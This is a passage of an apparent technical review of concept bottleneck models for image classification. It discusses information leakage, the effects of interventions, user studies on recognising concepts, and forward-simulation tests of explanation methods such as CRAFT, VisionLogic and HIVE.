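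Their remedy is MCBM. In the version that Alshami and colleagues trained, each concept has one number, which the objective pulls towards 3 if the concept is present and −3 if it is absent. Training also adds random noise with a standard deviation of 1. Despite this noise, a classifier could still distinguish 3 from −3 in 99.9% of cases. But if crows had a value of 3.1 and ravens 2.9, the best guess from the noisy number would be right only 54% of the time, so using this difference would barely help the classifier.

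MCBM was the most accurate concept-based model on the birds and Pascal-Part, but only 72% and 77% of its concept predictions on those datasets were correct, compared with at least 95% for the other models. It also classified 72% of PartImageNet images correctly, far above the 12% possible with the true concepts, so the noise didn't stop the leakage, at least with these settings.

### The case for benign leakage

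Mateo Espinosa Zarlenga, who led the work on CEM, argues in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* that some leakage is justified because labelled concepts rarely cover a whole task, the same problem that led to CEM. If a set of animal concepts omits "scales", a model restricted to that set will often fail to recognise reptiles. The choice is then between a model that leaks and one that is too inaccurate to use. Even a model without leakage could only partly explain such a task, because the missing concept couldn't appear in its explanations.

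Espinosa Zarlenga calls leakage benign if the representation of each concept divides into a part that an intervention changes and a residual part that it leaves alone, and two conditions hold:

- **Sufficiency:** the residual parts contain the information about the class that is in the image but missing from the concepts.
- **Localisation:** the information that a concept adds about the class is in the part that an intervention changes.

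To encourage this, the training objective adds a term, L_int, which is the classification loss with every concept set to its true value. The classifier then has to use the corrected concepts, and the residual only has to supply the information they lack.

The main example is a bird classifier with 22 labelled concepts and 500 extra unlabelled activations. With a strong weight on L_int, it reached 73.3% accuracy, against 47.6% for an independently trained model with only the 22 concepts. The two models predicted the concepts about equally well. Their largest weights were also on nearly the same concepts, with an average of 4.3 of the top five matching for each species. Two copies of the smaller model, trained from different random seeds, shared 4.5. When the larger model was trained without L_int, it shared only 2.0 with the smaller one.

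This is good evidence that a classifier can use its concepts despite leakage, but weaker evidence that the explanation is adequate, because the top five weights leave out the combined effect of the other weights. If 500 unlabelled activations each add 0.02 to a species' score, together they add 10. Those activations provide the extra 26 points of accuracy, and a person who reads only the concepts can't see how.

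### When a correct answer makes the prediction worse

Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues, including Espinosa Zarlenga, showed in *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-Based Models* (October 2026) that the two conditions are not enough. They study cases where a user corrects a wrong concept and the prediction gets worse.

Suppose, for example, that the class is "crow" exactly when a certain concept is present. The concept detector sometimes makes mistakes, and a residual activation z is 1 whenever it does. The classifier can learn to reverse the concept's value when z is 1, which makes every prediction correct. If a user then notices a mistake and corrects the concept's value, z is still 1, so the classifier reverses the corrected value and gets the class wrong.

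Verghese and colleagues prove that such harm can be arbitrarily large even when localisation holds exactly and sufficiency almost exactly. In their construction, a detector that is wrong 1% of the time falls short of sufficiency by only 0.08 bits, but correcting its mistakes can raise the average squared error by any chosen amount.

They also tested how often corrections do harm in practice. They built 80 sets of 50 bird concepts, trained models with extra unlabelled activations on each, and corrected the concepts one at a time in 512 random orders. With L_int, correcting all 50 concepts reduced the average loss slightly, but in 91.2% of the orders the loss was at some point higher than with no corrections. This matters because few users would check 50 concepts for every photograph.

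Verghese and colleagues therefore added a term that penalises any single correction for increasing the loss:

L_mono = average of max(0, loss after the correction − loss before it)

This reduced the share of orders with a harmful step to 51.4%, while accuracy stayed at about 78%. The percentages overstate the problem because they count any increase in the average loss, however small. The largest increase along an order averaged only 0.0054 with L_int and 0.0004 with both terms. Harm was more common when the 50 concepts left more of the task unexplained, which is also when the defence of leakage is strongest.

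Corrections can be harmful, and one likely cause is that they create combinations of concepts the classifier has rarely received. Park's model reduces this problem by updating the other concepts when a user corrects one. In Park's example with photographs of faces, three quarters of people with earrings also wear a necklace, compared with one quarter of people without earrings, so confirming that someone wears earrings raises the probability that they wear a necklace.

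### What leakage means without a labelled concept

These measures and remedies all need the true value of each concept, which models such as BotCL and LCBM don't have. Alshami and colleagues therefore measure leakage only for supervised models.

On datasets with human labels, researchers could pair each learned concept with the closest human one and calculate CTL as usual. This would make sense for LCBM's digit concepts, which match the human ones well. With a looser match, the result would be ambiguous. If a concept paired with "flowers" actually covers flowers and fruit, it contains different information about the class from "flowers" because it has a different meaning, not because information is hidden in it.

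Another approach is to compare a concept with its own rounded value:

I(ĉ; y) − I(rounded ĉ; y)

For the crows and ravens, this measure gives 1 bit, all from the difference between 0.83 and 0.81. It requires no labels, and it separates what a person reads (present or absent) from what the classifier receives. For a model whose concepts are exactly zero or one, the measure is always zero because the values hide no extra information, but without labels the concepts could still be an arbitrary code for the classes.

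The argument for benign leakage is also weaker here. It relies on people being unable to label every relevant concept, but a model that discovers its own concepts can add one for scales without extra labelling. The remaining reason to let a concept carry extra information is to keep the list of concepts short.

### BotCL and the area of a concept

BotCL's accuracy fell as Wang and colleagues strengthened the quantisation loss, which pushes concept activations towards 0 or 1. They explain that the exact activation encodes some information, such as how much of the image the concept occupies, and that a stronger loss removes this information.

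BotCL adds up attention across the cells of a grid, so a yellow head that fills three cells gives a higher activation than one that fills a single cell. The classifier can then use the size of the head as well as its presence. Someone who knew this might accept "how much yellow head" as the meaning of the concept, in which case using the size wouldn't be leakage. But someone told only that the concept is present would be missing part of the reason for the prediction.

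The fall in accuracy doesn't measure the leakage exactly. Wang and colleagues note that an extreme penalty can make gradients vanish, so some of the fall may come from poor training. As the penalty increased on the synthetic shapes, the concepts covered their matched shapes less reliably and became less pure, which suggests that the penalty damaged the concepts. A cleaner test would keep the trained concepts fixed, round their activations to zero or one, and fit a new linear layer to the rounded values. ICBM's results show that a model with enough concepts can avoid this loss of accuracy.

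### More information about the image

LCBM's embeddings can carry much more extra information. De Santis and colleagues tracked the information in these representations with an information plane, a graph of the concepts' mutual information with the image against their mutual information with the class. Each model traces a path across the graph during training.

Most of the rival models gained information about the class but lost information about the image, even SENN and the reconstruction version of BotCL, which are trained to make their concepts describe the image. With LCBM, both kinds of information increased throughout training. De Santis and colleagues present this as an advantage because they require concepts to capture the key features of the image.

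Galliamov and colleagues would regard the same curve as a warning sign. They treat information about the image that isn't needed for the concepts or the class as a source of leakage, and they penalise it directly. Their objective for supervised models is to maximise

I(Z; C) + I(C; Y) − β I(X; C)

where X is the image, Z its features, C the concepts and Y the class, and β sets the strength of the penalty. They criticise CEM, which also uses embeddings, because its information about the image keeps rising without any later compression.

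The penalty did not reduce the models' accuracy overall. A standard soft model improved from 70.8% to 72.7% on the birds, and from 79.7% to as much as 86.0% on aPY, another dataset with labelled attributes. On a set of animal photographs, accuracy hardly changed. These results weaken the idea that concepts must retain a lot of detail to be useful for classification, though they come from models with concept labels.

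The information plane can't settle the dispute over LCBM because it doesn't show where the information is. A yes-or-no concept present in a fifth of images can hold at most 0.72 bits, so 30 such concepts can hold at most 21.7 bits about an image. The embeddings have no comparable limit, and the prior doesn't penalise what they hold, so a rising curve could come from details of the concepts or from the background.

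### What happens when LCBM's concepts are flipped

De Santis and colleagues also tested whether LCBM's predictions depend on its concepts by flipping each concept with a given probability. They expected accuracy to fall as that probability rose. When a flip switched a concept on, they used its prototype as the embedding.

Accuracy fell strongly on five of the seven datasets. On CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet, LCBM had one of the largest drops of any model. De Santis and colleagues find this notable because interventions often have little effect on supervised models with embeddings unless those models have had special training, which LCBM doesn't need. Alshami and colleagues saw this weak effect in CEM. When they deleted bird concepts in order of importance, CEM's accuracy averaged 46.5% across the deletions, compared with 9.7% for a standard soft model.

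The exceptions were MNIST parity and the skin lesions, where De Santis and colleagues describe the effect as minimal. On parity, accuracy fell "only to 50%", which is about what guessing between odd and even would achieve, so the flips removed essentially all of the model's advantage over chance. Accuracy below 50% would not show that a model relies more on its concepts. If every concept flips, an image of a 3 loses its concept for 3 and gains the concepts for the other nine digits, five of which are even. A model that weighted all the digits equally would then answer "even", and it would get images of all the other digits wrong for the same reason.

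The skin lesion results are harder to explain. If one of the four classes is much more common than the others, a model could keep a high accuracy by predicting that class whenever the concepts are scrambled. The predictions might also depend on only a few of the 14 concepts.

Even the large drops in accuracy don't show that predictions depend on what the concepts mean. Switching off a concept such as "vehicle" also removes its embedding, so accuracy would fall even if the concept were meaningless and the classifier relied on background details stored in the embedding. The flips confirm only that the information passes through the concept layer, which LCBM's design already guarantees.

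### Replacing each embedding with its prototype

A more informative test would keep the list of active concepts and remove only the details. For every concept that is present, researchers would replace the embedding with that concept's prototype tⱼ and measure accuracy again. The score of class i would become

score of class i = Σⱼ φᵢ(tⱼ) zⱼ

where zⱼ is 1 if concept j is present and 0 otherwise, and φᵢ is the network that calculates the weights for class i. The prototypes are the same for every image, so the weights would be too. On Tiny ImageNet, LCBM would turn into a fixed table of 6,000 weights, one for each pair of a class and a concept, which a person could print and check.

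If accuracy stayed close to the original 57.8%, the predictions would rest mainly on which concepts are present. If it fell to, for example, 35%, about 23 points of accuracy would depend on details missing from the list of concepts. De Santis and colleagues don't report this test, although their flipping experiment already uses prototypes for the concepts it switches on.

A fall in accuracy might only mean that the networks φᵢ produce poor weights when given a prototype, because they never receive one during training. Training a new linear layer on LCBM's yes-or-no values would avoid this problem and show how well those values alone predict the class.

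Researchers could test what the embeddings contribute by swapping them between images. Suppose a photograph of a pickup truck and one of a bus both activate "vehicle", and researchers swap their "vehicle" embeddings. If the predicted classes also switch, the embeddings contain most of what distinguishes a truck from a bus. If swapping the embeddings between photographs of two pickup trucks, one on a road and one in a field, changes the prediction, the concept that people would call "vehicle" contains information about the background.

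## What people could recognise and name in user studies

Calling one of LCBM's concepts "vehicle" assumes that other people would look at the same photographs and think of vehicles too. The researchers who built a model aren't the best judges of this, because they know what they hope to find and can choose which concepts to display. So some have shown their concepts to people who had no part in the work.

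### Four ways to ask

In an intruder test, a person sees several images that activate the same concept and one intruder that doesn't, and has to pick out the intruder. A correct answer shows that the other images share something the intruder lacks, but it doesn't show what the person thinks that is. The result also depends on the choice of intruder. A lorry among four flowers would be easy to spot, but more people would miss a leafy shrub, even though the concept is the same.

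Chang and colleagues introduced the test in 2009 for topic models, which group words that tend to occur together in documents. They asked people to spot a word that didn't belong with the main words of a topic. Other researchers later used the test for image concepts, including those from ACE (2019), which clusters similar image segments, and CRAFT (2023), which finds recurring patterns in the features of square patches.

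In a set-completion task, a person sees images of one concept and picks another image that belongs with them. The wrong options usually come from other concepts, so people can fail because the concept is incoherent or because two concepts look alike.

In free naming, people say in their own words what the images have in common. Of the tasks, this is the closest to how someone would use an explanation, but the answers are hard to compare. "Bill" and "beak" mean the same thing, and "bird" and "blackbird" may describe the same photographs at different levels of detail.

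Choosing from a fixed vocabulary avoids this problem, because two people either pick the same phrase or they don't. But someone may choose a phrase they would never have thought of, such as "curved edge", because nothing else on the list fits better. A short list also makes chance agreement more likely. Two people who choose at random will agree 10% of the time with ten phrases and 33% of the time with three.

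All four tasks test only recognition. Someone could name every concept and still be unable to predict what the classifier will do.

### Choosing phrases for BotCL's concepts

Wang and colleagues used a fixed vocabulary to test BotCL. They recruited 20 people for each MNIST concept and 30 for each bird concept through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks. Each person looked at test images with the concept's attention map and chose the phrases that best described the highlighted regions, or "None of them" if nothing consistent stood out. For comparison, the researchers also tested random scribbles and regions they had marked by hand on the same images.

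| Images | Highlighted regions | Found a pattern | Agreed on the phrase | Overlap between concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Marked by hand | 1.000 | 0.838 | 0.071 |
| MNIST | BotCL | 0.825 | 0.581 | 0.199 |
| MNIST | Random scribbles | 0.122 | 0.163 | 0.438 |
| CUB-200 | Marked by hand | 0.949 | 0.595 | 0.512 |
| CUB-200 | BotCL | 0.874 | 0.530 | 0.549 |
| CUB-200 | Random scribbles | 0.212 | 0.198 | 0.574 |

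The "found a pattern" column gives the share of answers other than "None of them", and the next column gives the share of pairs of answers that matched exactly. The last column measures how similar the answers for different concepts were, so a low value means people gave different concepts different descriptions.

On the first measure, people found a pattern in 87% of the answers about BotCL's bird concepts, close to the 95% for regions marked by hand. They also rejected nearly 80% of the random scribbles, so they weren't just being agreeable. The results for digits varied more between concepts, with a standard deviation of 0.288, so people must have found some of them much harder to recognise than the average suggests. One digit concept seemed to represent a missing stroke, which is hard to describe because the area is blank.

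Agreement was lower. The score of 0.530 for birds would result if 22 of the 30 people chose one phrase and the other eight each chose a different one. Hand-marked regions scored only 0.595, so most of the disagreement about birds seems to come from the task rather than from BotCL. BotCL was much further behind the hand-marked regions for digits.

The agreement scores also seem to leave out "None of them" answers, which made up 79% of the answers for the scribbles on bird photographs. Agreement there would be at least 0.62 if two such answers counted as a match and at most about 0.05 if they counted as a mismatch, but the reported value is 0.198. If the scores do leave these answers out, then by a rough calculation from the two measures, two people looking at the same BotCL concept would both find a pattern and choose the same phrase about 40% of the time, for both digits and birds. For regions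 marked by hand, the figure would be about 84% for digits and 54% for birds.

The weakest result is the overlap between bird concepts. BotCL scored 0.549, which is closer to the 0.574 for random scribbles than to the 0.512 for regions marked by hand. Wang and colleagues conclude that the concepts are distinct from one another, but the digit results support this better than the bird results do. The hand-marked regions barely beat the scribbles, so this measure may not separate good bird concepts from bad ones.

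Attention maps make the task easier because they show people where to look. If a concept's map always highlights the head, people can agree on "head" regardless of what the concept responds to there. The random scribbles don't control for this. A better control would be a map that always highlights the same part of the bird but is unrelated to the model.

### Intruders, completed sets and free names for LCBM

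De Santis and colleagues gave 72 people 18 questions each, half about LCBM's concepts and half about BotCL's. The study had three tasks:

- **Intruder:** people saw five images and looked for the one that didn't belong. They could answer "None", which counted as wrong.
- **Completion:** people saw four images of a concept and chose another that belonged with them. The wrong options came from other concepts for the same dataset.
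- **Naming:** people described a set of images in one or two words, or wrote "no pattern".

De Santis and colleagues report that people did better with LCBM's concepts than with BotCL's, by up to 25% in finding the intruder and up to 64% in completing the set. To compare names, the researchers used a language model that turns phrases with related meanings into similar vectors. The similarity between the names people gave the same concept was up to 0.35 higher with LCBM.

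"Up to" means these are the largest differences, and the typical ones were smaller. The percentages are probably percentage points, because De Santis and colleagues use them that way elsewhere. For example, they describe a 51-point lead in accuracy on Tiny ImageNet as an increase of up to 50%.

On that reading, the 64-point lead, the largest, partly reflects how little sense people could make of BotCL's concepts. LCBM can't have scored more than 100%, so BotCL scored at most 36% in that comparison. Guessing would have been right at most 25% of the time, since people had at least four options in the sample completion question, which shows corals and has the fourth image as its right answer.

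In the intruder test, someone who picks one of the five images at random will be right 20% of the time, but someone who answers "None" when unsure will never be right by luck. A 25-point lead is substantial in either case. It means that the share of questions in which people really saw the pattern differs by 31 points (25/0.8) if everyone who was unsure guessed, and by 25 points if they all answered "None".

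### How much the LCBM study can show

The study had many participants but probably tested few concepts. Each person answered nine questions about LCBM, or three per task if the questions were split equally. LCBM has 211 concepts across the seven datasets. If everyone answered the same questions, the study tested at most nine of these concepts, and the largest lead in each task may come from a single question.

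Adding participants doesn't make up for testing only a few concepts. If people can recognise 60% of a model's concepts and researchers pick three at random, there is a 22% chance that all three will be recognisable and a 35% chance that at most one will be. The same model could look excellent or poor depending on which concepts were picked. De Santis and colleagues don't say how they chose theirs, so it isn't clear that the choice was random.

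The choice of images also matters, because they all came from the models' dictionaries, which show each concept's top seven training images. On CIFAR-100, a concept active in a fifth of the 50,000 training images would appear in 10,000 of them, so the dictionary would show fewer than one in a thousand. People may find the top images coherent even if the concept is much less clear in an ordinary photograph. LCBM's loose match with human labels across the full range of CIFAR-100 images suggests that this does happen.

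Some of LCBM's concepts are also easy to recognise for reasons that have little to do with detail. In CIFAR-10, one concept contains horses and another trucks, so an intruder from almost any other concept would stand out. Other concepts seem to represent dark or light backgrounds, which people may overlook because they look at the animals first. The answer to the sample intruder question was a black bird. People who chose it because it was a bird and people who chose it because it was black would both be counted as right, but they would expect the concept to be active in different photographs.

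BotCL may also have been at a disadvantage. De Santis and colleagues describe the questions as sets of images from the dictionaries and don't mention attention maps. BotCL's concepts often cover a small region, such as a bird's head, and without the map a person sees five whole birds. LCBM computes its concepts from features of the whole image, so whole photographs suit it better. In the study by Wang and colleagues, participants saw the maps and found a pattern in 87% of answers about BotCL's bird concepts.

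Training may be another reason for the contrast, because the BotCL models that De Santis and colleagues trained were much less accurate than the original ones and may have learned worse concepts. BotCL was also the only model the study used for comparison. SENN might have been harder to beat, since its concepts matched human labels better than BotCL's on all five labelled datasets.

Most participants were men, and most were in their twenties. This probably has little effect on whether people recognise concepts in images of flowers and trucks. It would matter more for skin lesions, where a dermatologist might recognise a concept that looks like random blotches to other people, or dismiss one that seems obvious to them.

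### What similar names can hide

The two studies' results aren't comparable because the similarity score for names gives partial credit, while BotCL's study used exact matches. For example, "flowers" and "plants" would count as different phrases in BotCL's study but as similar names in the other.

The similarity of names within a concept also needs to be compared with their similarity across concepts. If people called every CIFAR-10 concept "animals", their names for each concept would match perfectly, but they couldn't tell the concepts apart. De Santis and colleagues report only the similarity within each concept. They also don't say how they handled answers of "no pattern". Two such answers would have a similarity of 1, so including them would make an unrecognisable concept look like one with an agreed name. If BotCL received more of these answers than LCBM, including them would have understated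 LCBM's lead.

People can read more into a concept than its name supports, even when everyone accepts the name. For a photograph of a woman in a kimono, De Santis and colleagues name two active concepts, human faces and clothing. They then say that LCBM predicted "kimono" by recognising an Asian woman and the clothes she was wearing. A concept for human faces doesn't specify that the woman is Asian. That detail comes from the photograph, and it makes the explanation sound more complete than the two names do. The concept embeddings may contain such information, but no one has shown that they do.

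### Telling apart the concepts of one class

*Towards Human-Understandable Multi-Dimensional Concept Discovery*, by Grobrügge, Kühl and colleagues, used a harder version of the matching task. Its method, HU-MCD, explains a classifier that has already been trained, so it isn't a concept bottleneck model, but it also has to find concepts without labels. It cuts photographs into segments with the Segment Anything Model, which outlines objects and their parts, and groups the segments that the classifier represents similarly.

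The study compared HU-MCD with ACE and with MCD, an earlier method that highlights regions on a coarse grid instead of cutting out segments. Each person saw a photograph with one region highlighted and chose which of five concepts the region belonged to, with each concept illustrated by ten examples. All five concepts came from the same class, so for a photograph of a zebra, every option was a concept found in zebra photographs. In LCBM's completion task, the wrong options could come from completely different kinds of object.

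The 41 participants, recruited online, answered five questions for each method. They also marked the candidate concepts they could recognise and described each in one or two words. Grobrügge and colleagues turned the descriptions into vectors and compared these vectors within and between concepts.

| Measure | HU-MCD | ACE | MCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct matches | 70.2% | 42.9% | 31.2% |
| Concepts marked as recognisable | 67.1% | 45.7% | 50.3% |
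| Recognisable, with a description of their own | 61.0% | 37.8% | 38.4% |
| Similarity of descriptions, same concept | 0.49 | 0.39 | 0.41 |
| Similarity of descriptions, different concepts | 0.28 | 0.29 | 0.38 |

People recognised half of MCD's concepts, slightly more than with ACE, but recognition alone wasn't enough for them to match regions reliably, and they got only 31% right. Grobrügge and colleagues explain that MCD's concepts for a class were often very similar, so someone may recognise three concepts as "zebra stripes" and have no way to choose among them. Descriptions of different MCD concepts were almost as similar (0.38) as descriptions of the same concept (0.41), which fits this explanation.

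Someone who picked one candidate at random would be right 20% of the time, but participants could pick up to three, or none. Grobrügge and colleagues don't explain how they scored multiple choices. If an answer counted as correct whenever the right concept was among the choices, someone who picked three at random would score 60%. The researchers also excluded participants whose accuracy was below 20%, which raises the averages a little. Neither problem is likely to explain the 27-point lead over ACE, because each participant answered questions about all three methods under the same rules.

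It is hard to tell whether HU-MCD leads because it finds better concepts or because its neat outlines make any concept easier to see than blocks on a grid. Showing MCD's concepts with HU-MCD's outlines would separate these explanations. People also contributed indirectly to HU-MCD's concepts, since the Segment Anything Model learned from outlines that people had drawn. The result therefore suggests that human knowledge of where objects begin and end can help make concepts recognisable, even if nobody labels the concepts.

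The segments showed some concepts that a developer would want to know about. For one frog species, a concept showed human hands, presumably because people often hold the frogs in photographs. An obvious name such as "hands" is useful because it makes clear that the concept isn't part of the frog.

### Checking names that a computer proposed

With thousands of concepts, asking people to name each one takes too long, so Hill and colleagues used CLIP to propose names and asked people only to check them. Their model was trained on ImageNet with broad concepts, such as "vehicle" and "plant", which their method then split into narrower ones. To name a narrower concept, they trained a linear classifier to recognise its images from CLIP's features, applied the classifier to 20,000 common English words and chose the word with the highest score. This is a variation on DN-CBM's naming method.

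Twenty people, mostly students, colleagues, friends and family, answered two kinds of question. The first asked whether the proposed name was an example of the broad concept, as in "Is a ship an example of a vehicle?". The second showed a photograph that the method had assigned to the narrower concept and asked whether it showed the thing named. Random words and photographs served as controls.

| Question | Yes | The same thing | No | Not sure |
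|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proposed name is an example of the broad concept | 60.6% | 7.3% | 27.4% | 4.8% |
| Random word is an example of the broad concept | 3.8% | 0.2% | 91.3% | 4.7% |
| Assigned photograph shows the named concept | 54.8% | – | 38.7% | 6.5% |
| Random photograph shows the named concept | 0.9% | – | 97.9% | 1.2% |

Hill and colleagues report a success rate of 67.9% for the names, counting "the same thing" as a success. A name that means the same as the broad concept adds nothing to it, so 60.6%, which excludes those answers, is the fairer figure. Neither figure measures whether the names fit the images, because the question doesn't involve any images. If CLIP had named a group of ship photographs "lorry", people would still have agreed that a lorry is a vehicle.

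The question about photographs is the better test, and more than a third of the answers were "no". A "no" could mean that the narrower concept is incoherent, that the method assigned the photograph to the wrong concept, or that CLIP chose a bad word for a good concept. DN-CBM's "toaster", which seemed to respond to corroded metal, would fail for the last reason. Showing people the same images and asking them to name the concept in their own words would help to distinguish bad names from bad concepts.

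Random photographs are also an easy comparison. Most ImageNet photographs contain no ship, so nearly all of them fail to match the name "ship". The model has already classified the photographs in a narrower concept of "vehicle" as vehicles, so people might accept a vague name for them just because they show a vehicle. Other photographs of vehicles would have been a stricter control, because they would test whether the narrower concept adds anything to the broad one, for which the model had labels.

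### Exaggerating a concept in a generated image

The top images for a concept usually share many features, so people have to guess which one matters. In *Restyling Unsupervised Concept Based Interpretable Networks with Generative Models*, Parekh, Bouniot and colleagues (2025) try to remove the guesswork by changing one concept while keeping the others fixed. BotCL could do this for digits, but its decoder couldn't generate photographs. Parekh and colleagues' model, VisCoIN, uses a generator already trained to produce realistic photographs of birds, faces or cars.

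A small network converts the concept activations into input for the generator, which redraws the original photograph. The user then multiplies one activation by four, redraws the photograph and compares the two versions. Increasing one activation made a bronzed cowbird's red eye larger, so the researchers named the concept "red eye". A user who saw only seven photographs of cowbirds could not tell whether the concept was the eye, the dark feathers or the shape of the bill.

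The displays also show that some concepts mix several features. On photographs of faces, one concept changed both squinting eyes and a beard. With another generator, one concept controlled both a smile and long hair. A person who saw only the top images might well have named it "smile" and missed the hair.

Parekh and colleagues named the concepts themselves and used automatic measures to test them. In one test, they generated two versions of each photograph, one with a concept set to zero and one with it set to twice its highest activation. They trained a classifier to tell the two versions apart. It was right 85% of the time for the average bird concept, compared with 73% for FLINT, an earlier unsupervised model. High accuracy means the concept changes different photographs in a similar way.

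A concept can be consistent and still have more than one meaning. For faces, consistency rose from 85.5% to 93.8% with the generator that produced the mixture of smiles and long hair. A concept that always adds both is perfectly consistent, and is probably easier for a classifier to detect than one that adds only a smile.

Another test used a network trained to recognise the 312 labelled bird attributes. For each concept, Parekh and colleagues looked for the attribute it affected most reliably. On average, strengthening the concept raised that attribute's probability by more than 0.1 in 64% of the photographs, compared with 40% for FLINT. This links the concepts to features people have named, but choosing the best of 312 attributes after seeing the results makes a good match by chance more likely.

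The redrawn birds also lose detail. VisCoIN classified 79.4% of the original photographs correctly but only 58% of its own reconstructions. A concept that depends on something the generator can't draw may appear to do nothing, or to affect only the features that the generator draws well. Generated images should therefore be more reliable for showing that a concept mixes features than for ruling it out. To test whether generated pairs lead to more accurate names than top images, a study would need to show the same concepts to two groups of people, one with each kind of display.

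### Scores that stand in for people

User studies are slow, and each retrained model needs a new one. The polysemanticity scores that Alshami and colleagues compared are partly meant to replace these studies. The older score automates free naming by measuring how much a vision-language model's descriptions of the highlighted regions vary.

Alshami and colleagues give two reasons why having a model describe highlighted image regions in words can go wrong. The regions depend on an arbitrary threshold for what counts as highlighted, so the model may have to describe a fragment that no person would recognise. One phrase may also cover things that look quite different. Their own score, which doesn't need words, agreed better with human judgments.

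The published user studies suggested that the sparse autoencoders' concepts mostly have one meaning each. Agreement with a score based on a concept's strongest images adds only limited support, because the score, like a study that shows people only those images, leaves out images where the concept is weakly active. The models had low coherence scores, which cover every image where a concept is active. People might therefore also judge the concepts more harshly if a study drew its images from the whole range of activations, including the weak ones that the classifier also uses.

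## Whether recognisable concepts help people understand or predict the classifier

People who can name a concept may still not know how the classifier uses it. Suppose a classifier that tells huskies from wolves has learned a concept for snow. Anyone who looks at the images that activate the concept most strongly will call it "snow", but they won't know from this whether snow counts towards "wolf", towards "husky" or hardly at all. Researchers therefore need to test separately whether people can use the concepts to predict or judge the classifier's behaviour.

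The usual test is forward simulation, in which a person predicts the classifier's output for a new image. The aim is to match the classifier even when it is wrong. If it calls every animal in the snow a wolf, the right answer for a husky in the snow is "wolf". Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021), in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, measured how much explanations help by comparing two groups of people:

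utility = accuracy after studying explanations / accuracy without explanations

If the first group is right 75% of the time and the second 60%, the utility is 1.25. A score below 1 means the explanations made people's predictions worse. The highest possible score depends on the task. When people without explanations are right 90% of the time, perfect predictions give a utility of only 1.11, so scores from easy and hard tasks aren't directly comparable.

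### Heat maps in the first studies

Colin and colleagues tested six kinds of heat map. Participants studied five images with the classifier's output and, in most groups, a heat map for each image. They then predicted the output for seven new images, and repeated both steps twice more with further training images. The new images had no heat maps, because a heat map can reveal the output. For example, if a method highlighted the left half of the picture for "husky" and the right half for "wolf", participants could predict every output correctly without learning what the classifier had detected.

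The study collected data from 1,150 people online, and about 240 per task remained after screening. In the first task, the classifier relied on the background to separate huskies from wolves, and the best heat maps, from Grad-CAM, had a utility of 1.34. In the second, on leaves from two plant families, the best methods reached 1.13. The third used kit foxes and red foxes, which the classifier often confused, and no heat map significantly improved people's predictions. One group in each task received maps unrelated to the classifier. In the husky and wolf task, these maps had a utility of 0.95, so having something extra to study didn't help by itself.

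Colin and colleagues also found that automatic measures of faithfulness, which test how well a heat map reflects what drives the prediction, poorly predicted the map's utility. They suspect that heat maps failed on the foxes because the maps show where to look but not what to look for. If the ears of both foxes are highlighted, a person still doesn't know whether their shape, size or colour matters. In *Sparks of Explainability*, a doctoral thesis that grew out of this work, Fel (2024) gives the same limitation as a reason to turn from heat maps to concepts.

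### Concepts in the same test

*CRAFT* (Fel, Picard and colleagues, 2022) tested two concept-based methods, ACE and its own CRAFT method, on the same tasks. *VisionLogic* (Geng, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) later tested both again alongside a new method. All three methods find concepts in an already trained classifier, so none of them is a concept bottleneck model.

VisionLogic starts from the features that the network passes to its final layer. For each image, it adds up their contributions, largest first, until the total gives the same prediction as the whole network. This typically takes one feature for a ResNet-50 and three for a vision transformer. VisionLogic then treats each selected feature as present or absent, using a threshold fitted for the predicted class. It looks for a region of the image that, when blurred, makes the feature count as absent. People see a box around that region.

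The blurring test links the box to the feature, but sometimes only loosely. On ResNet-50, VisionLogic's search found a suitable region for 90% of the features, but a search using randomly placed rectangles of about the same size found one for 81%. The accepted regions from VisionLogic's search covered a median of 46% of the image, which is a large area for a single concept.

Geng and colleagues recruited 531 people, of whom 465 passed the screening. Each person saw either one kind of explanation or none. They studied 5, 10 and then 15 training images, and took a test after each set. The table compares the utility scores from the two papers.

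| Explanation | Husky or wolf, CRAFT paper | Husky or wolf, VisionLogic paper | Two foxes, CRAFT paper | Two foxes, VisionLogic paper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Map unrelated to the classifier | 0.95 | 0.92 | 0.94 | 0.93 |
| ACE | 1.15 | 1.01 | 0.78 | 0.93 |
| CRAFT | 1.53 | 0.89 | 0.87 | 0.92 |
| VisionLogic | – | 1.25 | – | 0.98 |

On the husky and wolf images, people who had studied VisionLogic's explanations correctly predicted the classifier's output 85% of the time, compared with 68% for people without explanations. Both this difference and VisionLogic's lead over ACE and CRAFT were statistically significant. This is good evidence that concepts found without labels can reveal a simple bias.

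A third task in the VisionLogic study, with otters and beavers, is less conclusive. VisionLogic's utility was 1.10, close to the task's maximum of 1.12 and significantly higher than that of ACE or CRAFT. It was also higher than with no explanation, but not significantly (p = 0.16), with only 18 people in the VisionLogic group and 22 in the group given no explanation.

CRAFT's utility score on the huskies and wolves fell from 1.53 in its own paper to 0.89 in the later paper by Geng and colleagues, who used adapted datasets and a different recruitment website, and showed every method's concepts as boxes on the image. Boxes suit VisionLogic, which finds its regions that way, while the original CRAFT study showed example patches with heat maps of each concept. Removing the heat maps in that study lowered CRAFT's score to 1.38. A utility score therefore reflects the display, the images and the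 participants as well as the method. In each paper, the researchers' own method also scored best on this task.

No concept-based method beat the group without explanations on the foxes. In the later study people predicted the output 86% of the time without help, which left little room for improvement, but in the earlier study they did so only 60% of the time. Showing people what the classifier detects, as well as where, has not yet solved the problem Colin and colleagues identified.

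CRAFT's concepts were fairly recognisable. In an intruder test with five image patches from one class, people without expertise found the odd one out 61% of the time and machine learning experts 70%, against 20% for guessing. A method can therefore pass a recognition test and still fail to help with prediction, although the intruder test used different images from the fox task and so doesn't prove that people recognised the fox concepts.

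### Explanations that make mistakes convincing

Users may care more about knowing when to reject a classifier's output than about predicting it. *HIVE* (Kim, Meister and colleagues, 2021) tested whether people can tell when to reject it, in 19 studies of 50 people each. It compared Grad-CAM with three classifiers that have explanations built in: ProtoPNet; ProtoTree, which also matches parts of the image to example parts but arranges the matches in a decision tree; and BagNet, which adds up evidence from small regions of the image.

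In one task, people saw a prediction with its explanation and judged whether the prediction was right. In another, they saw explanations for four possible classes and chose the correct one. The researchers hid the class names and used bird species so people had to rely on the explanations. The last column of the table covers only images the classifier got right.

| Method, bird images | Right predictions believed | Wrong predictions believed | Correct class chosen from four |
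|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 72.4% | 67.2% | 71.2% |
| BagNet | 75.6% | 57.6% | 45.6% |
| ProtoPNet | 73.2% | 53.6% | 54.5% |
| ProtoTree | 66.0% | 62.8% | 33.8% |

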